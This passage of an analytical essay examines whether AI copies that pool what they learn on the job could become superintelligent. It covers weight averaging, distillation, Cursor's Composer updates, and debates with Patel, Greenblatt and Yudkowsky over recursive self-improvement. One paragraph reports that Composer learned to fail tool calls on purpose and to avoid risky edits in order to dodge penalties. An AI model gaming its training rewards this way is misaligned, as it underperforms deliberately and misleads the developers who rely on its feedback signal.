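Both copies start the next round at 1.1. Copy B's training lowered the weight to 0.8, but the new value is higher than the one it started with. If 0.8 was right for its job, copy B may now do that job worse than before it was trained. Training can lower the weight again in the next round, and over many rounds the copies may reach values for their other weights that suit both jobs.

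Averaging across a large fleet can also dilute what each copy learns. If only the billing copy changes a certain weight, and raises it by 0.2, an equal average over a thousand copies raises it by just 0.0002. The developer could add the changes instead, but if many copies changed the same weight in the same direction, that could make the total change much too large.

### When averaging fails

Averaging the copies' weights can fail completely if the copies have found different solutions to the same problem. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. Its task is to return the number it receives. Copy A learns the weights 1 and 1, and copy B learns −1 and −1. Both copies work perfectly, because −1 × −1 is also 1. But the averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns 0.

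Real networks have an enormous number of equivalent solutions like these. *Collaborative Deep Learning Across Multiple Data Centers* (2018) notes that models trained separately on limited data may settle on different solutions, and their average can then perform worse than any of the individual models.

Starting from the same weights makes this less likely. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* describes a test with two models that learned to recognize handwritten digits from different small datasets. When both started from the same random weights, their average had a much lower error on the full dataset than either model alone. All copies of a language model start from the same weights, so they have this advantage too.

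Averaging the weights of AI copies can fail if the copies train separately for too long. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) attributes failures to weights that are too far apart, either because the models started with different weights or because they processed too many batches between exchanges. A nightly merge should therefore work better than a yearly one, though copies that learn very different jobs might move too far apart even in a day. These experiments are old and used small networks, so they help explain why averaging can fail, but a developer can't use them to decide how often to merge a fleet of modern language models.

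### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer with many specialist AIs can train a single model on their work. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of one or more "teachers". The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) covers both learning from several teachers and learning from an agent's own earlier experience, as long as the student keeps what it learns.

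In the fleet, the billing and leasing copies would each work through thousands of examples, and the student would train on both sets. The teachers' weights don't have to match, so this avoids the failures of averaging. It takes more compute than averaging, because the developer has to run every teacher on many tasks and then train the student. The student can also miss anything the examples don't show, such as how the billing copy handles a rare kind of dispute.

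Some of an agent's ability may come from its harness, the software around the model. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that a student model doesn't reliably learn what its teacher adds beyond the harness, even when both use the same one. The paper proposes getting the same teacher's next action with and without the harness, then training the student to prefer the action chosen with it. Students trained this way did better on several sets of long tasks and learned how to recover when they got stuck. They seem to have kept lessons like this in their weights while still reading the current state of the task from the harness. The billing copy, trained this way, would learn what to do about a stalled claim but leave the list of open claims in a database.

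*What fully automated firms will look like* takes the idea much further. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, that constantly sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. It might do this through written summaries, by sharing networks' internal representations, or by editing its own weights to add particular insights. Fan's self-editing model is a small step towards such weight editing, although it was correcting its own habit, not absorbing another copy's lesson. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

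### Keeping old skills

Any method that changes the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at an old job as it learns a new one. Suppose the billing job works best when a certain weight is 1.0, and a new job works best when it is 2.0. If the developer trains the model only on the new job, the weight moves towards 2.0, because the training program no longer measures mistakes in billing. If the developer mixes in some old billing examples, the program measures those mistakes again and has to find a combination of weights that works for both jobs. This requires storing the old examples and training on them again.

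Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, says that to add something new to a model, developers have to retrain it on everything it already knew. A reader objected that this was exaggerated, since developers can continue training an existing model with some of the old material mixed in. That is still very different from how people learn. The brain seems to divide the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex, which changes more slowly.

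Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids some forgetting by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Two designs from Google go further. Titans has a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a network "fast" weights that change immediately and "slow" weights that preserve older knowledge.

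HOPE, a model built with Nested Learning, did better than standard designs on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, whereas Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led the work, also doubted that it was enough.

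Forecasts of when AI will achieve continual learning vary widely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from mid-2026, describes that kind of learning as still to come. Fan's experiment is a sign of progress, but it didn't test learning on the job over months.

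### What deployed systems do

In 2026, a model's weights still normally stayed fixed during use, so when Claude remembers something about a user, it is reading from a separate database. ChatGPT's memory also stores past conversations. These memories belong to individual users, so what an assistant records about one user isn't shared with copies serving others. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models with LoRA, which trains new weights, but each customer does this for its own purposes.

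Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the clearest example of a deployed model whose weights change through use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it. The company collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards. It uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

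The gains were modest in a comparison with live users: the model's edits stayed in their code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor also reported results for Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

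Composer's copies all use the same weights, and Cursor trains the next version on their combined records. Because the copies don't learn separately, Cursor doesn't have to merge incompatible weights, but the model can learn only from what the records and rewards capture. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It later learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems, but a bad lesson that gets through the tests can reach every user in the next update.

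Developers also use pooled records for larger, less frequent updates. Elon Musk said that his company xAI, which develops Grok, had trained a new model partly on data from Cursor, according to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026). Cursor says that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was trained partly on text written by AI models, which can pass some of what one model knows to another. Tesla's self-driving model can similarly learn from the records of millions of drivers.

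The cost of running models also favours a single set of weights. A chip can load a weight once and use it for many users at the same time. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. Someone with a personal version of the weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. A large company could generate enough traffic to justify its own version, but most individuals couldn't. Patel accepts that merging many separate versions back into the main model may be harder than updating one user's weights, though he expects developers to solve that too.

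## The argument that shared learning alone could produce superintelligence

Cursor's Composer learns from all its users at once, but it has only one trade, and the gains Cursor reported were small. Patel thinks the same kind of pooling could produce a superintelligence if the AI learned as well as a person and worked in every trade. His argument, in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, goes roughly like this:

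1. AIs come to learn on the job as people do.
2. Employers put copies of them to work in most occupations.
3. The copies can merge what they learn.
4. So one AI in effect learns every job in the economy.
5. An AI like that may in effect be a superintelligence, even if nobody improves its algorithms any further.

The words "any further" matter because the first premise already requires better algorithms. Patel wrote the essay to explain why he didn't expect those algorithms soon. His claim is about what would happen once someone had found them.

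The argument rests on Patel's view that workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. If most of a person's ability comes from experience, an AI with everyone's experience should be far more able than any person.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, goes further and predicts that continual learning will be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level, ahead of AI that writes better AI. He takes his picture of the process from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents do jobs, each with a "cognitive core" of general ability plus the knowledge its job needs. They bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", a central model that trains on many agents' lessons in batches. In this version, only the central model needs the knowledge for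 every job.

### Learning on the job

Part of Patel's evidence that AI can't yet learn this way is that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need a course for every program, so Patel takes this spending as a sign that the companies don't expect their models to learn on the job soon. This is fairly weak evidence, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it, as Patel accepts for browsers.

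The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI and human learning may differ only in degree. He guesses that people at work learn mostly by seeing for themselves, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work similarly. Today's AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

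Greenblatt's more serious objection is that learning from few examples may take a lot of computing power. Patel wrote that an AI able to learn on the job might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", and Greenblatt finds this reasonable unless the learning takes that much computation. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to be using 10^27 in a single training run before long. If AI could learn with as little computation as the brain, the operations in one such run would be enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. If the same learning took a thousand times as many operations, they would be enough for about three. So even if all of Patel's premises are true, the fleet could still improve slowly, because the developer's computing power limits how much it can learn.

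Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, because developers can make up for inefficient learning with more computing power and far more practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar reply, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reprints both. In June 2025 Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI programmers in early 2028. He thought they would speed up research on algorithms so much that an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. He therefore gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

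Patel finds this order of events very implausible. He doesn't see how an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover a learning algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. But AI has since solved problems that defeated experts for decades. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about ten thousand agents that could message one another but didn't learn on the job as people do. A learning algorithm may still be harder to find, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while nobody has an equally clear test of how well an AI would learn a job over several months.

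The argument also depends on how suddenly continual learning arrives. In his June essay, Patel predicted a huge jump in the value of AI once developers solved continual learning, though he expected a broken early version first. By December he was comparing it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its input, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected some company to release a product it called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. If so, the first fleets would be poor learners, and the "explosion" would begin as a gradual improvement in ordinary products. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the limitation would more likely remain until someone discovered a trick that removed it.

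### Longer context and more computing power

Nathan Lambert, writing on Interconnects, doesn't think AI has to learn as people do. He calls continual learning, in Patel's sense, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expects a model to behave as though it had learned a worker's job if it has all of the worker's documents, messages and past results, and enough computing power to reason about them. By one estimate, everything he had published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens. Claude and Gemini could already take in a million tokens at once, yet he had never tried giving a model the whole archive. He expected tools that gather this kind of context to arrive in 2026, and AI that seems to adapt rapidly to follow in 2027.

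*When Memories Get Good* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Mowshowitz adds that few companies have put anything like the effort that goes into training a person into teaching an AI one job. An American doctor spends four years in medical school and about four more in residency, and many other employees cost their firms money for years before they become profitable. When Patel's coding tool undid an optimization because its summary had left out the reason for it, Mowshowitz suggested recording the reason in a code comment, as a human programmer would.

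Patel hasn't changed his mind, and in August 2026 he was still using his saxophone example against note-taking on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Lambert's approach seems to suit a single worker better than a fleet. If each of a thousand copies wrote 1,000 tokens of notes a day, or roughly 750 words, together they would fill a million-token input on the first day. After that, each copy could read only a selection of the notes. It could look up how to do almost any job, but it would notice a connection between two jobs only if it fetched the notes on both.

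Lambert also accepts that his kind of continual learning may not lead to what others call superintelligence. Harder work, such as original research in biology, would require abilities that models must acquire through further training. He may well be right about most office jobs, but his approach supports Patel's conclusion less than it supports the earlier premises.

### Practice on real problems

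Patel expects employers to take on copies quickly once AI can learn like a person. Drawing on a post by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants settle into a new economy without waiting decades for it to adapt to them. An AI would settle in even more easily, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes. Hiring would also be less risky, since an employer who was happy with one copy could order another just like it.

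However, a copy has to do a job before it can learn it, so someone has to put up with a beginner's mistakes. Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidize customers who let models train on their work, and may withhold the best models from those who refuse. Many employers would have good reason to refuse, because what a copy learned at one law firm could help copies working for the firm's rivals.

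Even with willing employers, learning could be slow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Patel that AI needs work in the real economy to become generally superintelligent, but expects the process to be laborious and expensive. He argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that companies have no data for practising most things. Text about a job usually describes the work without recording the steps. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Reed compares today's training for most other jobs to teaching a chess program with commentary and no games. Learning more from each example would not help an AI with tasks for which it has no examples.

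An AI company could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that AI researchers shut inside a data centre could tell whether they were succeeding. They would be improving scores on tests they had designed themselves for work they didn't yet understand. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In what he describes as a more speculative part of the argument, Reed also suspects that some of the data can't exist in advance. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until someone offers it to them, so a simulator would have no data to copy.

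Reed's argument is a stronger objection to FOOM than to Patel's view. It also supports Patel's reply to Kokotajlo, because isolated researchers would struggle to judge which of two continual-learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. I find this the least convincing use of the argument.

Developers can test a learning algorithm on puzzles and games it has never seen, and Lambert points to rapid progress on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles built for that purpose. An algorithm that passed might still fail in a hospital, but researchers could at least discard the ones that did badly on the tests.

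The main problem for Patel's fleet is delay, since some mistakes, like those in a badly drafted lease, take years to show. Composer gets feedback much sooner, because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Even so, Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy and needed large batches of sessions to make progress. They expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, although each response will then cover a finished piece of work.

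### Diminishing returns to more copies

Patel accepts that each new copy will probably add less than the one before. He expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work, and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would find anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of copies, so that each further gain required multiplying that number.

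A simple model shows how this could happen. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that remembers every situation it has met and fails on every new one. How fast it improves depends on how common each situation is. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reaches the same result for people and machines that master a situation by meeting it once.

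Suppose the frequency of a situation falls as the inverse square of its rank. The second most common situation then comes up a quarter as often as the most common, and the tenth a hundredth as often. After n encounters, the copies have probably met every situation that comes up more than about once in n encounters, or roughly the √n most common ones. The situations they have not yet met together make up about 0.69/√n of the work.

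As an illustration, suppose each consultant copy meets ten situations a day and the fleet merges its lessons overnight:

| Copies | Situations met on the first day | Chance that the next situation is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 per cent |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.49 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.069 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.022 per cent |

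Merging helps a lot at first. On its second day, a copy working alone would find about one situation in five unfamiliar, compared with one in 145 for a member of the thousand-copy fleet. But the second thousand copies add little, and cutting the unfamiliar share tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies.

Other jobs could have very different curves. If a job consisted of 1,000 equally common situations, after 10,000 encounters the chance that the next situation was new would be about 1 in 22,000. If frequency fell more gently, in inverse proportion to rank raised to the power 1.1, a hundred times as much experience would cut the share of encounters that were unfamiliar by only about a third. Routine billing may be closer to the first case, and emergency medicine to the second.

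The model probably understates what a good learner could do. As Novikov acknowledges, it leaves out generalization and the transfer of skills, so a copy in the model that has dealt with nine odd invoices is no better prepared for the tenth. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studied neural networks trained on artificial data with a layered structure. When the networks sorted examples into classes, their errors eventually fell at the rate the simple model predicts. But the feature frequencies didn't change the long-run rate when the networks predicted the next token, as language models do, so the inverse-square example is a poor basis for forecasting how a fleet of language models would improve.

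Rare situations can also matter more than their frequency suggests. One that comes up once in ten million cases might be a large fraud or a fatal drug reaction, and after one copy had seen it, every copy in the fleet could recognize it. So the millionth consultant might be worth having even if it learned nothing new on most days.

Copies may also gain less from sharing because some lessons are useful only where they were learned. A biologist told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and that every job is full of small tasks like this. He uses the example to show why AI needs to learn on the job, but it also suggests that a lesson about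 one laboratory's slides may be of little use to a copy working in another. This fits the experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which a user's own preferences helped agents far more than lessons from other users did.

### Whether knowing every job is enough

If the fleet succeeds, one model would be able to do every existing job as well as an experienced worker, a far wider range than any person has. But Good's ultraintelligent machine also has to surpass the best people at each intellectual activity, and this model would only match experienced workers. Patel himself notes that the best few people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing AI with a typical worker overstates what it can contribute.

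Sutskever uses a different standard for superintelligence. According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, he imagines something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who can learn any job extremely fast, and agrees with Patel that such a mind is superintelligent before it knows the jobs. By this standard, the superintelligence comes from the learning procedure rather than from shared learning, and work in the economy adds the knowledge. Patel's first premise requires only an AI that learns as well as a person, so his argument depends on the pooled experience to make it superintelligent.

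If many copies do the same job, their pooled experience can make them somewhat better than the best human workers. In the consultant example, a person who meets ten situations a day, 250 days a year, would meet something new about once every 46 working days by the end of a forty-year career. A thousand copies would collect 25 times that career's experience in their first year, after which each copy would meet something new about once every 229 working days. This would make the copies more reliable than any veteran, but it wouldn't necessarily give them better ideas.

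Knowing many jobs could help a model come up with ideas, because a method that is routine in one field may solve a problem in another. A model with the combined knowledge could make such links, but it might not. As Transformer notes, AI models may already hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and that alone hasn't made them superintelligent. But most of that knowledge came from text, and Reed's distinction between describing a job and doing it gives some reason to think that experience would be more useful.

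How a fleet stores its lessons could also make these links less likely. *Experience Scaling* (2025) describes a network of deployed models that sorts lessons by type and sends each type to its own server, so a model with a question searches only the relevant server. This makes lessons easier to find, but a copy with a billing problem would never see a solution filed under logistics.

Discoveries that no worker has made are harder still, because the copies can't collect them from anyone's experience and would have to make them themselves. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large group of agents can find something that people hadn't. But the researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. They didn't try using just one agent, so we can't tell from the result how much the sharing contributed.

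Large groups of agents also have diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* finds that the amount of code agent organizations produce grows more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grows faster. It also cites evidence that coordination helps less as individual agents get stronger. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and in some teams that number cannot rise above a fixed limit. A thousand copies of one scientist may therefore contribute much less than a thousand different scientists.

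But research is one of the jobs the fleet would learn. Copies working as chemists or mathematicians could practise making discoveries, and what they learned about choosing experiments might be useful in many fields. Patel's argument supports the conclusion that an AI could do most existing work better than the people who do it now, provided that it can learn on the job at a reasonable cost. The last step of the argument, that the AI could also discover what people couldn't, depends much more on the copies doing research than on those handling bills and leases.

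## Whether shared learning and recursive self-improvement are the same mechanism

Shared learning and recursive self-improvement (RSI) are two mechanisms in principle, because a fleet of AI copies could learn a million jobs without getting any better at learning. They are easy to distinguish while no copy works on AI. A copy that learns to bill insurers, for example, adds to what its fleet knows. But a copy that learns to do AI research may change how the next fleet learns, so the distinction becomes much harder to draw once many copies work on AI. A real fleet would probably soon combine the two mechanisms, since some of what its copies learned would make them better learners or better researchers.

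### Four tests

In a simple case of recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI finds a better training algorithm, a developer uses it to train a successor, and the successor looks for the next improvement. Four tests distinguish this loop from the nightly merge.

One way to tell whether the two are the same mechanism is to compare what they change. A better training algorithm changes the learning procedure, so the successor learns more from the same examples, while a shared lesson about an insurer's codes changes only what the fleet knows. A developer could check for this difference by having the fleet's model learn a job unlike any it had done, once before a year of work and once after, with the same examples and computing power each time. If the later version learned the job no faster, the fleet had gained only knowledge.

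Another test is whether each gain speeds up the next. In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, this happens when p is above 0, and growth is explosive only when p is above 1. In the simple model of job learning, where the tenth most common situation comes up a hundredth as often as the most common, p is −1. A thousand copies that each met ten situations a day would know about 100 situations after one day, 200 after four days and 1,000 after a hundred days, so the total grows with the square root of time. Each gain slows the next because the copies learn the common situations first. The model leaves out any transfer between jobs, so p would probably be higher for a real fleet, but it would have to rise by 2 to reach 1.

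The two processes are also limited by different things. The fleet needs outside experience, which comes from doing real jobs and seeing the results. The research loop needs ideas, computing power and experiments, most of which a developer can supply itself.

Finally, suppose the developer froze the learning procedure. The research loop would stop at once, because nobody could use the better algorithms that the AI found. The fleet would keep learning from its work until there was little left to learn.

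### Science and neural circuitry

Yudkowsky made much the same distinction in 2008. People kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself recursively, and he answered that "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Farming fed more people and let some of them specialize as inventors, but he thought this was plainly different from a program rewriting its own code in memory. He wanted people to accept that difference before arguing about whether the two would behave alike, and he expected them to behave very differently.

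He thought people missed the difference because they can't observe their own cognitive algorithms. They can see what they know and which methods they use, so they give those all the credit. To see the effect of different circuitry, they would have to compare themselves with chimpanzees, which they rarely do. He also cited programs full of typed-in facts, such as Cyc, and wrote that without good algorithms there was "only a tape recorder playing back human words".

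By this standard, the fleet's lessons belong with science and farming. They are valuable, but they leave the circuitry alone.

Yudkowsky also argued that a group of minds is no substitute for a better one, just as four chimpanzees don't make a human or sixty squirrels a chimpanzee. A thousand scientists might between them read every paper in a field, but they would have to find connections between the papers by talking, which is a slow way to move information between brains. A single scientist who had read every paper could notice those connections directly, by association. Yudkowsky added that it would be foolish to replace a programmer who had ten years of experience with ten programmers who had one year each.

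This is a good argument against expecting too much from a fleet that shares notes, but it is weaker against a fleet that merges what it learns into one set of weights. The merged model is more like the single scientist than the thousand, because one network holds what all the copies learned. It might connect a billing problem to a method from logistics without anyone explaining the link. The programmer example also favours merging, because ten copies that pool a year's work each come fairly close to one copy with ten years of experience.

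The chimpanzee example still counts against it. Pooling the experience of four chimpanzees in one chimpanzee's brain would produce a very experienced chimpanzee. Merging likewise combines what the copies have learned, but it doesn't make the network larger or improve its design.

It is unclear how well large groups of AIs could do against one better AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who praise groups have never compared a hundred humans with one mind that had a brain fifty times the human size, but neither has anyone who prefers the single mind. He also joked that if separate brains were more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. A later reader replied that evolution had no gradual route to four heads, but thought the argument survived because two halves of one brain could have evolved to argue. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky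 on Doom from Foom 2*, a commenter describes a scenario that goes against Yudkowsky's view, in which an organization that finds better ways to coordinate many modest agents reaches a given level of capability before rivals that concentrated on making one model better at prediction.

### Culture as self-improvement

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the 2008 posts, thought Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on the brain. Brains may have stayed the same, he argued, but people also think with culture and machines, which have improved enormously. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should try to get a paid job without using a phone, a computer or the internet.

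*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) extends the objection to Yudkowsky's later report. Engineers' DNA hardly changed over the past century, but their "cultural software" improved greatly, and the response attributes the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, to this improvement. It also quotes the philosopher Bo Dahlbom: "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain". Engineers used computers to design better computers throughout the history of Moore's law. As one reader summarized the point, the trend already includes that feedback, so there is no reason to expect progress to exceed the trend when machines do more of the work.

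That conclusion goes too far. The old trend includes computers that helped engineers, but not ones that replaced them. When people stop being the slowest part of a process, it can speed up even if every other part was already improving. Tyler himself expected a dramatic change once humans were no longer part of the process.

A concession by Yudkowsky is stronger evidence against a sharp division between the two ideas. He accepted that people with more or less constant brains had made exponential or slightly faster progress, and wrote that the inventions of science and professional specialization had changed the exponents of human progress. In the growth equation, this means a fixed learning procedure combined with shared knowledge had reached a p of about 1, perhaps a little more.

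Longer records suggest the same thing. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population growth rate had risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. His model of that history has p above 1, so it leads to a singularity. In the model, more people have more ideas, the ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, all without anyone getting smarter.

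So a fixed learner can take part in explosive growth if its gains increase the number of learners. A fleet of copies might grow this way if its earnings paid for more chips. In the simple model of job learning, however, the number of situations the copies know grows with the square root of their total experience. Growth would therefore be faster than exponential only if doubling the number of known situations more than quadrupled the number of copies. A shortage of chips could prevent that even if customers were willing to pay.

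Phil Goetz, the commenter who had asked for equations, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. He agreed that a culture resembles a self-improving AI because it produces ideas that it uses to rewrite itself. But a culture's generation times are long and roughly constant, whereas he assumed an AI's would keep getting shorter. If he is right, the history of culture is reasonable evidence that shared learning can compound, but a poor guide to how fast it would compound in an AI.

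### Where a network keeps its learning procedure

The first of the four tests assumes that a developer can separate what a model knows from how it learns. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted this in 2008, because computers store programs as data. The reader also noticed that people can copy each other's knowledge but not each other's cognition, while AIs may be able to copy both.

Yudkowsky's reply to a similar objection helps make the distinction more exact. A commenter called Pearson had pointed out that human brains change, since adults grow new cells in the hippocampus and people born blind who learn Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he called a brain constant if its rules for adapting stay the same, even when its connections change. Pearson thought it was too early to assume that the brain's rules are constant.

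In a language model, some of those rules are in the training program, which adjusts the weights. Others are in the weights, because a trained model can learn a new task from its input. Training on experience doesn't change the program, but it may well change the rules in the weights.

In the discussion of his essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if a language model learned continually by training on its own records, the learning would come from the code that collects the data and runs the training. A fleet of copies could then change all its weights without changing its learning procedure.

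Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then gives it several textbooks on the subject as input. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, so eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without an understanding of matrix multiplication. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to work all this out each time it produces a token, and it starts again with the same weights for the next one. A student would also find the books unintelligible at first, but her brain would change as she read. Notes wouldn't help the model much either, because it wouldn't understand them any better than the books.

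A reader replied that the model could get past this limit by writing. It could put one new idea into words that suit it, read them back, and use them to reach the next idea. Reinforcement learning could make it better at writing such explanations and at noticing when one had failed, so training would improve the model's way of learning as well as its knowledge. Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing for current designs, but imagined a modified network whose weights would act as a learning rule and whose temporary activity would come to hold the new concepts.

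Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that language models can do more new mathematics than he expected, although a new proof doesn't always require new concepts.

For the fleet, knowledge and learning procedure probably differ only in degree. During a year of billing, a copy might learn thousands of facts about insurers. It might also learn to predict an insurer's reply before sending a claim, so that each surprise teaches it something. The facts are useful only in billing, but the habit would help in almost any job, and the same training run could put both into the weights. The before-and-after test with an unfamiliar job would show roughly how much of the habit had carried over. Even then, the improvement would start a loop only if the better learner also found the next improvement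 sooner.

### Five cases

The tests give different answers for different kinds of fleet:

| Case | What changes | Does each gain speed up the next? | Main limit | If the learning procedure stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed learner works in a million jobs | Knowledge | Only if lessons transfer or earnings pay for more copies | Outside experience | It continues until the work has little left to teach | Separate from RSI |
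| A developer runs more copies, and none of them learn | The number of copies | Only if their work pays for more copies | Chips, and demand for the work | It continues until the chips run out | Neither idea, only a larger workforce |
| Copies share a skill for learning faster | How the copies learn | Yes, while useful skills remain to be found | Ideas for better ways to learn | It stops, or soon runs out if only the training program is fixed | Overlaps with RSI |
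| Copies do AI research and share their results | The successor's learning procedure | Yes, though ideas also get harder to find | Ideas, computing power and experiments | It stops at once | RSI, with sharing as an input |
| A fleet's experience trains its successor | Knowledge, and perhaps how the successor learns | Only if the successor is better at learning or research | Outside experience and good feedback | It continues as shared learning | Depends on what the successor gains |

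The million jobs are the purest example of Patel's idea. In December 2025, Patel described billions of human-like intelligences on a server, copying and merging everything they learn, and expected this within a decade or two. Once somebody has built the learner, this copying and merging doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

Adding copies that don't learn is more like hiring than like shared learning or recursive self-improvement. A developer who buys twice as many chips gets twice as many workers, but the new ones are no better than the old ones at finding the next improvement. This also differs from the labour explosion, where the extra copies come from AI research that makes each one cheaper to run.

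A shared skill for learning is the hardest case to classify. Suppose one copy discovers the habit of predicting a reply before checking it, and sharing this habit lets every copy learn 20 per cent faster. If finding it took ten months and each later habit also added 20 per cent, the next would take about 8.3 months and the one after that 6.9. Even an endless series of such habits would take only five years to find, which is the pattern of an explosion. But if each new habit added only a fifth as much speed as the last, as with the compiler that ran on its own code, the copies would never learn more than about 26 per cent faster than at the start.

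The second outcome seems more likely for habits alone. People have found only a few methods that greatly improved learning, such as writing and controlled experiments. The training program and the size of the network would still limit what any habit could do. A fleet that could change those limits as well would be doing ordinary AI research.

### When a fleet's experience trains its successor

Developers already do a slow version of this. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a company usually collects feedback on one model and uses it to fine-tune the next.

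In the discussion of Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a reader imagined a much larger version. A million instances of a future model, Claude Opus 9, each gain a week of experience, about 19,000 years in total, and a month later that experience is part of the training data for Opus 10. The reader compared this with human history, in which each generation learns what it can and gives the next one a better start, and asked whether AI would need continual learning if its generations were that short.

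Byrnes replied that the step from Opus 9 to Opus 10 makes no real difference. A developer could use the same records to fine-tune Opus 9 itself, and the result would be much the same. This seems right, so whether a process counts as RSI can't depend on whether it produces a successor.

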